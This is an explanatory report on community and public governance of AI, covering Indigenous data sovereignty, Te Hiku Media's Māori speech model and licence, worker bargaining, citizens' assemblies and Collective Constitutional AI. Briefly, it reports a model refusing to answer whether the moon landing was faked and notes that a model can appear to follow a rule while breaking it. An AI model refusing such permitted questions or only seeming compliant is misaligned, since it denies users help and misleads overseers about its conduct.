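Developers need recordings of people talking to build a speech recogniser, and records of couriers' work to build software that schedules couriers. This gives the people who supply the data bargaining power. Supporters of community-led governance, in which the people affected make and enforce the rules, want data suppliers to use that power to decide whether anyone should build a system, what data it may use, and who benefits.

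Governance by communities and workers differs from ordinary human oversight mainly in that it starts earlier. A radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan can reject that reading, but usually has no say in whether the hospital buys the tool or what its supplier does with the images. According to an article that the United Nations (2026) published in September, Indigenous peoples should take part from the start in governing AI that uses their languages or knowledge, they should sit on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, and some knowledge should not be digitised at all. A reviewer at the end of the process cannot keep knowledge from being digitised, because by then it is already in the system.

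Indigenous peoples have written the most detailed rules of this kind, partly because outsiders have studied them for so long. In the 1990s, researchers collected blood from the Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona, to study diabetes. Other researchers then used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, which many donors said they had never agreed to. The tribe sued and got the remaining samples back in a 2010 settlement.

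### OCAP, CARE and Māori data sovereignty

OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. It dates from 1998, when a committee steering a health survey drew up the principles for First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains the four terms:

- **Ownership:** a community owns information about itself collectively, in the way that a person owns personal information.
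- **Control:** the community can direct all stages of research and data management that affect it.
- **Access:** the community can see data about itself wherever someone holds it, and decides who else may see it.
- **Possession:** the community physically holds the data.

Possession matters most in practice because it lets a community enforce its ownership. A nation that keeps its health records on its own server can refuse a request by not sending them. If a ministry has the records, the nation has to persuade the ministry to refuse.

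According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre, no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information. First Nations have therefore passed their own privacy laws, set up committees to review research, and signed data-sharing agreements with outsiders. Each nation interprets OCAP for itself.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) apply to Indigenous peoples everywhere. They respond to the open-data movement, which wants scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR). A dataset can meet all four criteria without benefiting the people it describes, so CARE adds collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous peoples have collective and individual rights to consent before anyone collects or uses their data. Whoever keeps the data should record where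 it came from, why it was collected, and any limits on reuse, so that later researchers know what the contributors agreed to.

The CARE principles don't specify what should happen when a community and one of its members disagree, for example if a woman wants to publish a recording of her grandfather and the tribe objects. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) leaves such disputes to local rules where they exist, and treats CARE as a minimum. It also says institutions should apply CARE to data they already have.

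Te Mana Raraunga is a network of Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, that campaigns for their rights in data. It holds that Māori data should be subject to Māori governance wherever it is, whereas "data sovereignty" usually means that data is subject to the laws of the country that stores it. Under the network's principles, Māori should decide which data is open and which is restricted, and governance should be stronger where people have given only a loose form of consent (Te Mana Raraunga, 2018).

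These principles set out what others ought to do, but they have little legal force of their own. Kukutai (2024) points out in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. A community that wants to hold a company to the principles needs a contract with the company or has to keep the data out of the company's reach.

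### Refusing, licensing and withdrawing data

Refusing is easiest before anyone has collected the data. A speaker can decline to be recorded, and a tribal council can turn down a research project. Once the data exists, whoever holds it can refuse to share it.

Licensing lets others use the data on certain terms. The weakest form is a label, a digital tag that communities can attach to material in museums and databases to state where it comes from and how they want people to treat it. Kukutai notes that some of these labels have no legal force, although they help institutions that want to behave well. A signed contract is stronger, because the community can sue someone who breaks it, but it binds only those who signed.

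Withdrawal is the hardest, because deleting a recording from a community's archive does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, which costs money and has to be repeated for each withdrawal. A community that runs the model on its own server and lets others send requests can replace it for everyone, but if the community has published the model for download, old copies stay in use.

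None of this helps much with data that companies have already copied. OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS, two large speech recognition models, can already transcribe Māori, and no tribe can recall them. The Havasupai could take back their blood samples because a limited amount was stored in known freezers. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance can ask companies to apply CARE to old data, but a company that refuses loses little. Communities have more influence over what nobody has copied yet, such as private archives, new recordings and the knowledge needed to tell good data from bad.

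### How Te Hiku Media gathered Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the small town of Kaitāia, has all three. Five tribes in the far north of New Zealand own it collectively. Governments suppressed the Māori language for decades, and by 2024 only about 71,000 people, 1.5% of the population, spoke it fluently.

The station began broadcasting in 1990 and interviewed elders who had grown up speaking Māori. The topics varied, but the main purpose was to let listeners hear how the elders spoke. Staff also recorded community meetings and events. Te Hiku's own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), recounts that elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and passed two resolutions that led the station to adopt digital technology. In 2014 the station launched its own online archive, which was particularly useful because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region.

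Te Hiku turned to AI because it had digitised thousands of hours of audio, and transcribing them by hand was slow. With a government grant in 2018, it set out to teach computers Māori and asked the community for recordings with matching text. People contributed nearly 400 hours. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* attributes this success partly to the trust that Te Hiku had built as a radio station.

Recordings from other archives came with conditions. In 2023, the public broadcaster RNZ agreed in principle to let Te Hiku train its tools on old radio programmes, the first time it had allowed this for AI. The national sound archive, which looks after the recordings, then consulted Māori. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the four conditions that followed. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings. RNZ supplies only unrestricted material that it has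 already broadcast. Te Hiku may not rebroadcast the material or use it for anything outside the agreement. The partners will review how well the tools handle dialects and names that have fallen out of use.

### A licence based on guardianship

Te Hiku calls itself the guardian of the data rather than its owner, and its licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. Any benefit from the data should go back to the people the data came from and support the language. Te Hiku does not release the data openly, and it judges requests for access by Māori custom.

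Outsiders can use the speech tools through an API, a service that lets their software send audio to Te Hiku's model and get text back. Kukutai reports that they must first sign a legally binding agreement. It forbids them to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data or build collections of Māori text and speech, or to do anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty.

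Te Hiku Media gives users more control over recordings they transcribe through its Papa Reo API than over those they make in Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. In Rongo, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of what users record and may train its models on it, as long as the purpose fits the licence.

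An open licence would let more people study the tools, find errors and adapt them for other small languages. Te Hiku objects that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so open release would mainly help those who already have computers and engineers. This is a good argument for withholding the recordings but a weaker one for withholding the models, which other small-language communities could adapt cheaply. Te Hiku's answer is Papa Reo, the programme behind the API. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, it aims to let smaller Indigenous communities create their own speech recognition tools.

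A New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz. No outsider seems to have tested the licence in court, so it is unclear how a judge would apply a ban that depends on Māori custom to a foreign company, such as one in California.

### How accurate the model is

Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the machine's transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I). They then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

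word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The error rate of Te Hiku's model fell from 27% to 10%, or from roughly one error in every four words to one in ten. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours over the same period, and that the team changed the model's design. The later data includes English and artificially generated speech. Te Hiku now puts the model's accuracy at 92% for Māori. The figure is 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to an article republished by Telkom University (2026).

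Te Hiku tests the model on recordings that it chose itself. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* why they rejected FLEURS, a standard test that covers about a hundred languages. Its Māori section has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly, and its sentences were translated from English Wikipedia. One translation described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional heaviness. Te Hiku's own test has 37 speakers, including native speakers born before 1930, whose speech their descendants most want to recover.

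As the model got better at transcribing those native speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is a bad test of Māori. The errors they found in FLEURS support this view, but a model tuned to its makers' own archive could show the same pattern. They acknowledge that their test favours the dialect of the far north. An independent test with speakers from other regions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

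The clearest example of the community's control is Te Hiku's decision not to release a new version of its model. The new version followed conversations better and had a lower error rate, but Te Hiku's language specialists noticed that it no longer handled a local pronunciation. In the far north, people often say "wh" as "h", so *whakamua*, meaning "forward", sounds like "hakamua". Earlier versions spelled the word correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

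The new model had a lower error rate, but the specialists blocked it because it did not work well for the people it was meant to serve. The engineers suspected that training on 930 extra hours of English had caused the model to write "h" wherever that sound occurred. They added about 90 hours of Māori with regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between Māori and English. This fixed the spelling and lowered the error rate further.

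The specialists were still reviewing at the end of a process, but under much better conditions than a developer who approves an agent's hundredth command. They knew the dialect and had time to read the transcripts. Community governance also gave them the authority to stop the release and a reason to use it, because they answered to the speakers and had no sales target to meet.

### Who pays, and whose computers

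Te Hiku had about eleven people working on data science in 2024. Most of the money for that work comes from the state. MBIE, a government ministry, has funded Papa Reo for seven years from 2020, so the grant should run out around 2027. The ministry has also funded a project on language tools for climate research.

Te Hiku's radio work is under pressure too. In June 2026, The Spinoff reported that the national Māori radio network had considered suing over the possible loss of its stations' state funding. The network's chair, Peter-Lucas Jones, also runs Te Hiku. The state broadcasting fund Te Māngai Pāho has since listed Te Hiku for up to $850,000, but that money is for news. If the station shrank, it would produce less new Māori speech each day.

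Selling access to the tools could replace some of this money, but Te Hiku's principles limit what it can sell. RNZ's recordings come with a ban on making money from them, and the licence excludes surveillance companies, which might pay well. A change in government priorities could therefore do more damage to the project than a company that ignores the licence.

Te Hiku also depends on outside technology. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post by Lee on the chipmaker NVIDIA's blog, describes how Te Hiku built its current model with an NVIDIA toolkit. But the model is small, with 120 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.55 billion in the large version of Whisper. It therefore needs far less computing power, so a community can realistically run it on its own machines. A chatbot that competed with those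 of the largest AI developers would probably need more computing power than a community has.

### A voice in Waikato, and other plans

In *A voice for the future*, the University of Waikato says it has built the first AI-generated voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Because it turns text into speech, someone with a copy could make it say anything in a voice that listeners associate with a real woman and her relatives.

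The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan has therefore not published the model. As of May 2026, he was discussing its future with the three tribes that the speaker, Katipa, belongs to. According to Telkom University, Keegan thinks the tribes should hold guardianship, not the university. A company in Wellington has donated a year of web hosting and computing power.

Te Hiku's five tribes owned the station long before it made any AI, so it was clear who would decide. In Waikato, the model came first, and the researchers then had to find its guardians. Three tribes may want different things, and the speaker's family also has a claim. The blogger Taiuru sees a similar problem with Te Hiku's licence and proposes five new versions based on the traditional levels of Māori society. These would make it clearer whether a family, a clan or a tribe has to consent, but a company would need more signatures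 and some projects would stall.

Disputes over who speaks for a community also arise outside Indigenous communities. A parliament speaks even for people who voted against it, but elections and courts settle who may sign an agreement. Many communities have no agreed equivalent for data, and a developer can exploit this by making a deal with whichever group is friendliest.

Outside these two projects, much community AI is still at an early stage. First Languages AI Reality, a First Nations-led programme at the Montreal institute Mila, aims to build speech tools on the same principles. In July 2026, participants in another Mila programme presented a dental app that stores health data locally and a teaching platform trained on cultural knowledge. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes the presentations as pitches to an audience that included investors,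 so the products are at most prototypes.

New Zealand's tribal leaders have proposed an independent monitor for the government's use of AI and a public register of its algorithms, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*. Their data platform, Te Whata, is already running. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it gave tribes vaccination rates by neighbourhood, so they knew where to send their teams. The data came from government agencies, which could presumably stop supplying it.

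A community can also work with a large company. In July 2026, the Māori Language Commission and Google announced that Google Maps would pronounce Māori place names more accurately (Tukaki 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*). The change will reach far more people than Te Hiku's apps, but Google still decides what else the product does.

### What workers can demand

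Workers can bargain together and stop work, though they lack tribal authority. Their main concern is often algorithmic management, in which AI software supervises people by assigning tasks, setting pay, rating performance or imposing discipline.

Spanish law has required companies since 2021 to tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions or jobs. A union can use this information to argue against an algorithm, but cannot veto it. German works councils, which staff elect to represent them, have more power. An employer may not introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance until the council agrees or a conciliation board decides. A council that has to assess AI can also call in an expert at the employer's expense. But in 2024, a court in Hamburg let a company allow ChatGPT without its council's consent, because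 staff used private accounts and the employer could not see what they did.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, gives couriers and drivers something close to an audit right. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must cover the expense. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

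That last rule could produce another reviewer who clicks "approve". In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court had already found something similar at Uber, where human involvement in some decisions to dismiss drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. The drivers won access to information about how the system had judged them.

In a worker data trust, trustees manage data for a group of workers and have a legal duty to act in their interest. One driver's file reveals little about how an algorithm sets pay, but trustees with thousands of files might be able to work it out. They could compare pay across drivers, give the results to a union, or license the data to a city for traffic planning. The British non-profit Worker Info Exchange, which supported the Amsterdam cases, has pursued this idea by helping drivers request their data.

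Worker data trusts are still mostly a proposal. The platform keeps the original data, so a trust gets only what the law forces the platform to hand over. The platform can also delay or send files that are hard to use. A trust needs enough members to find patterns in the data, and money for analysts and lawyers. Drivers who change jobs every few months have little reason to pay for either.

### The Hollywood writers' agreement

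The contract that ended the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America is a good test of what bargaining can achieve, because its article on AI deals with use, pay and data in turn. Hollywood's writers had stopped work for 148 days. The main clauses are these:

- **Definition:** the article covers generative AI, which learns patterns from data and produces content. It leaves out older tools, such as those for visual effects, and software for analysis. A program that predicts which scripts will make money could therefore fall outside it.
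- **Authorship:** an AI is not a writer, and its output is not "literary material". A studio cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit by having a chatbot produce the first draft.
- **Disclosure:** a studio that gives a writer material made with generative AI must say so. The writer has no easy way to check.
- **Use:** a writer may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require the writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write.
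- **Meetings:** each studio must meet the union at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss how it uses AI and plans to. The talks are confidential, and the union gets no right to inspect the systems.
- **Training:** the two sides did not agree on whether companies may train AI on writers' scripts. The union kept its right to argue that they may not.

The agreement protects writers' pay and credit well, because a studio gains less from using AI if it must still pay a human in full. Unlike the CARE principles, it is a binding contract that the union can enforce through arbitration. It gives writers a say in how they work with AI but does not let them stop studios from using it.

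The writers' agreement achieves least on data, because the studios own most of the scripts and the companies that train the largest models did not sign it. A union can bargain only with an employer, and many of the people whose work trains AI are not employed by the developer. The agreement also ran for only three years, until 1 May 2026, so writers have to defend its AI clauses each time they negotiate.

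### Ostrom's conditions for a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that shared a resource without ruining it, even though each user gains by taking more and everyone bears the cost. In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers have shared mountain pastures for centuries. A rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed over the winter. The rule was easy to check, and it limited each family's share.

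In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements of this kind with ones that had collapsed, and identified eight principles the successful ones tended to share. She drew them from cases involving pastures, fisheries and irrigation, and didn't present them as a recipe. The table applies them to Te Hiku's speech data.

| Ostrom's principle | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Mostly met: five tribes own the station, and API users sign an agreement |
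| Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Mostly met: custom guides access, and benefits should return to the source |
| Those affected can help to change the rules | Partly met: elders set the direction, but Te Hiku writes the licence |
| Monitoring by people who answer to the users | Partly met: Te Hiku can watch its own service but not copies elsewhere |
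| Penalties that increase with repeated or serious breaches | Unclear: the API licence bans certain uses but sets no scale of penalties |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Partly met: custom can settle disputes among Māori, but outsiders may have to go to court |
| Governments respect the users' right to make rules | Partly met: the state funds the work and recognises the language as a Māori treasure, but no law protects collective data rights |
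| Several levels of organisation for larger resources | Met: tribes, stations and a national network each have a role |

Te Hiku does well on the principles that concern its own community and less well on those that concern outsiders. This weakness matters because the main threat comes from outside. People in Kaitāia can't count the copies of a recording on a server in another country the way neighbours in Törbel could count one another's cows.

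Data also differs from a shared pasture, which recovers if farmers remove the extra cows. Copying a recording leaves it just as useful to its first owner, but a community whose data is copied loses control over later uses and the chance to bargain, and it can lose both through a single breach. Penalties that start gently and increase work well among neighbours who will meet again, but they do little against a company that needs to copy the archive only once.

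Ostrom's principles apply better to the resources behind the data than to the data itself, because those resources can run out. Te Hiku has a few language specialists, a limited budget and the goodwill of families who lend their recordings. If one project took all the specialists' time, other projects would have to wait, and if one deal betrayed a family's trust, other families might stop contributing. The five tribes can govern these resources themselves, whatever happens to the recordings that companies already have.

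## Citizens' assemblies and publicly written rules for AI

Five tribes can govern a speech recogniser for their own language because everyone knows who they are. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no such community, and nobody can say who speaks for them all. One way to represent so many people is a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to reflect the population, which studies a question and makes recommendations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 of them by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to urban planning, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. AI companies have borrowed part of the idea by asking samples of the public what rules their chatbots should follow.

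### How an assembly works

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* begins with the question, the budget and the timetable. The organisers then typically send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people. Most ignore them, so the organisers draw again from the volunteers, using quotas to match the population in age, sex, region and education. Over several days the members question specialists and people with a stake in the matter, meet in small groups with a facilitator to discuss what they have heard, draft recommendations and vote on them. The recommendations go in a report to whoever commissioned the assembly.

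Members of a citizens' assembly study a question for days before giving their views, whereas many people who answer an opinion poll will never have thought about it before. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people judge different proposals. An assembly better shows what the public would think if it had time to study the question. But by the end its members are no longer typical of the public, and people who did not take part may not accept conclusions that took the members four weekends to reach.

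*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are best at judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear. For example, a hospital has to choose how many false alarms to accept for each extra bleed its software finds, and patients have as good a claim to make that choice as radiologists. An assembly is no use for urgent technical problems, such as finding out why the software has stopped working during the night.

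### How Polis finds points of agreement

Online tools cost less and can involve more people. In Polis, a website for large-scale consultation, participants read each other's short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements but can't reply to them, which prevents most discussion, including quarrels.

The software arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses a statistical method, principal components analysis, to turn the table into a flat map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into clusters. Nobody tells it in advance what the groups are. Finally, it gives each statement a score for group-aware consensus. With two groups, the formula is:

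group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Multiplying the shares of each group that support a statement penalises statements that the larger group likes and the smaller one doesn't. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 80% of each group supports scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A statement supported by 95% of group A and 50% of group B also has 80% support overall, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

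### A constitution by a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by a method called Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, the constitution. During training, an AI model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the training then favours answers of that kind. Anthropic wrote the original list itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to see what would happen if the public wrote the list instead.

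*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements to a modified version of Polis and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements. The software found two groups of opinion, one almost twice the size of the other. To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the public statements with the highest consensus scores until they also had 95 ideas. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

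The researchers merged similar statements from the public and reworded each as an instruction for choosing between two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its instructions were about what the model should do than what it should avoid.

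The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The last two rows below use Elo scores, which compare models by how often human raters prefer each one.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

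Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. It corresponds to raters preferring the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It also explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

On political opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model, which was trained on rules that called for impartiality, more often declined to give an opinion.

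The experiment shows that ordinary people can write rules a developer can use without making the model noticeably worse. Anthropic adopted little of the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a much longer document describing the company's own vision for Claude. According to *Claude's Constitution*, many people inside and outside the company contributed, as did several Claude models, and the document is the "final authority" on that vision. In March 2026, the company also published interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears, which Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes as the largest study of its kind. About eighty times as many people took part as in the constitution experiment, but they described their experience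 rather than voting on rules.

*Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of an open model in Switzerland first wrote a charter of 11 principles, then surveyed Swiss residents to see whether they agreed. People can easily agree with a principle about treating others with courtesy, and a survey of this kind cannot reveal a principle that the developers never thought of. The developers plan to open the charter to wider participation.

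### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI began in 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 to experiment with "democratic inputs to AI", ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems follow. One team asked 500 people, chosen to represent the United States, how a chatbot should respond in divisive situations, such as when a user asks for advice about abortion. *OpenAI x DFT* describes how the team compiled the values that participants considered wisest into a "moral graph", which a developer could use in training.

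OpenAI ran the most substantial recent exercise, because it said what it did with the answers. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 contentious prompts and explained the ranking. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on data about human preferences rather than from the rulebook.

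Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives one example of an accepted proposal and one of a rejected proposal. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the topic, party or politician. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. The refusal seems right, because a participant who judges one tailored letter has no reason to consider how ten million of them would affect an election.

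### What happened to the rule on erotica

A large share of the participants also wanted ChatGPT to write erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI already intended to allow this but deferred it until it had done more research and built safeguards.

Less than two months later, in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would go ahead with the feature. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from those three groups. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports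 that the company said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

So the public preferred what the company already planned to do, but people with more influence prevailed. Employees can resign and investors can withhold money, while survey participants have no further role once the survey closes.

OpenAI may still have made the better decision. It acknowledged, as a limit of the study, that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. An assembly would have heard evidence about both before voting. The episode therefore supports giving the public more time and information rather than leaving it out.

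### Taiwan's alignment assemblies

Governments can turn recommendations into law, so their assemblies have a better chance of changing something. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Collective Intelligence Project's programme of "alignment assemblies" in May 2023 to bring the use of AI into line with what people want, according to the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*.

The main event took place online on 23 March 2024. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised it with the ministry and a Taiwanese university, according to the lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. Participedia, a catalogue of public participation projects, records that 447 randomly recruited citizens met in 44 small groups for an afternoon, and that 436 of them completed surveys before and after. They discussed how to use AI against false information, deepfakes and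 forged media. One of the four topics was whether to rely on stronger self-regulation by large platforms.

Under the recommendations, large platforms would identify, manage and secure information so that people could choose which platforms to trust. The results were advisory; Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs called them "important references" for policy and planned to meet with interested parties in late April.

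Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, describes a much stronger outcome. Tang says more than 85% of the participants were happy with a package of measures, the rest could live with it, and a law regulating the advertisements followed within two months. According to official sources Tang cites, deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. The law is probably the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. According to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*, the act imposes large fines on social media platforms that leave up verifiably fake and misleading content, such as a video of a celebrity promoting a product they don't endorse. Parliament passed it in July 2024, so the two months may refer to the government's draft.

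If the figure is right, the fines probably caused most of the effect, and a government could have introduced them without an assembly. The account also comes from Tang, who ran the process. Still, this is the best example so far of public deliberation on AI followed quickly by a law. The assembly may have helped by showing politicians that voters from different groups would support a measure the platforms disliked.

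### Who takes part, and who sets the terms

No sample in these exercises matched the public closely. Anthropic's experiment excluded people who had no familiarity with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have removed a large minority who will also have to live with AI. The survey company's tools also couldn't balance the sample by race. OpenAI required its participants to read English. In Taiwan, 12 of the 44 groups were made up of people who worked with digital technology, a much larger share than in the population. Defenders can reply that any of these samples resembles the public better than the few hundred employees of one company who make the decisions now.

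A representative sample can also overrule minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the cut-off of 0.723 meant that a statement needed at least 72% support in each group, even if the other group was unanimous. But the method protects only minorities who vote alike often enough to form their own group. People with disabilities may be spread across both groups, and their place in the public constitution depends on the goodwill of others.

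*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls agreement on a single set of values for AI an "illusion of consensus". People are divided, for example, over how human an AI should seem. Huang and colleagues, however, found little polarisation, with the shares agreeing and disagreeing about 75 percentage points apart on the median statement. Both findings can be true, because most people want a chatbot to be honest and kind but disagree about what it should do when the two conflict. The public constitution left such conflicts to the model. OpenAI suggests that models might eventually have several sets of defaults for people with different values. This would work for tone and perhaps for erotica, but not for political targeting, which affects people other than the user.

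Organisers also influence the answer through what they ask. Anthropic's participants began with 21 example statements from the researchers, seven of them inspired by the company's own constitution. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference among 275 statements, which is plausible. The moderation is more worrying, because the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model could not do so. AI agents can now send emails, so they could report a crime, and it would be useful to know whether the public thinks they should. The researchers did publish the anonymised data and list their decisions, so others can check and criticise them.

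One way to include more people is to let AI represent them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an AI agent interviews each person in a short scripted chat, asking one question at a time, and ends by promising to do its best to represent them. This costs little, but people can change their minds when they deliberate, and an agent with only a few earlier answers has to guess whether the person it represents would have. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introduces essays that include a critique by Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels of simulations that replace real participation in this way.

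### Advisory and binding input

Public input is advisory if the body that asked for it may ignore it, and binding if that body must carry it out. An intermediate arrangement can require the body to respond publicly to every recommendation and give reasons for any it rejects.

Recent European exercises on AI have been advisory. In November 2025, 40 citizens from French-speaking Switzerland discussed what role AI should play in society and made 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents these alongside a survey of 734 residents. The organisers, mainly two universities, wanted to inform public debate, so a proposal takes effect only if a parliament or company adopts it. In Ireland, 24 people discussed AI in healthcare in the last months of 2024 and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial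 intelligence in health sector* (2025). In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a full citizens' assembly on AI, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

*Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers aren't really listening to citizens' concerns about AI and need to rethink when and how they consult the public. People who give up several weekends for an assembly and never get an answer from policymakers will be harder to recruit for the next one.

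Making the results binding would solve this problem but create another, because voters could not hold forty randomly chosen people accountable for a bad decision the way they can vote out a government. A duty to respond to the recommendations, or a referendum on them, avoids giving the final decision to people who are not accountable. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favors a global assembly, ideally combined with local referenda, but acknowledges that there may not be enough time for one.

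Some defenders think an assembly could help even without legal power. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, and leaves for a hare only if they stop trusting the others to stay. Landemore and Tang think that companies and governments would likewise prefer to slow down together but fear that their rivals will not. To reassure each other, they need verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom the developers engage, and who apply the developers' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang want that witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of developers and governments.

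The argument depends on every participant preferring the stag. A government that expects to win the race and doubts that the danger is serious would keep going even if it trusted everyone else. An assembly would also need inspectors to report what was happening inside the data centres, and governments or companies would have to let them in.

### Whether public rules help to catch violations

A published rule gives outsiders a standard for judging an AI's behavior. For example, someone who knows that a chatbot is supposed to present all sides of a question can complain when it doesn't. But finding violations requires testing, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed the public's principles. When they prompted the model with one of the principles, its responses tended to agree, while the other model's tended to disagree. This is weak evidence that their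 model followed the principles, since a model can produce responses that agree with a rule and still break it.

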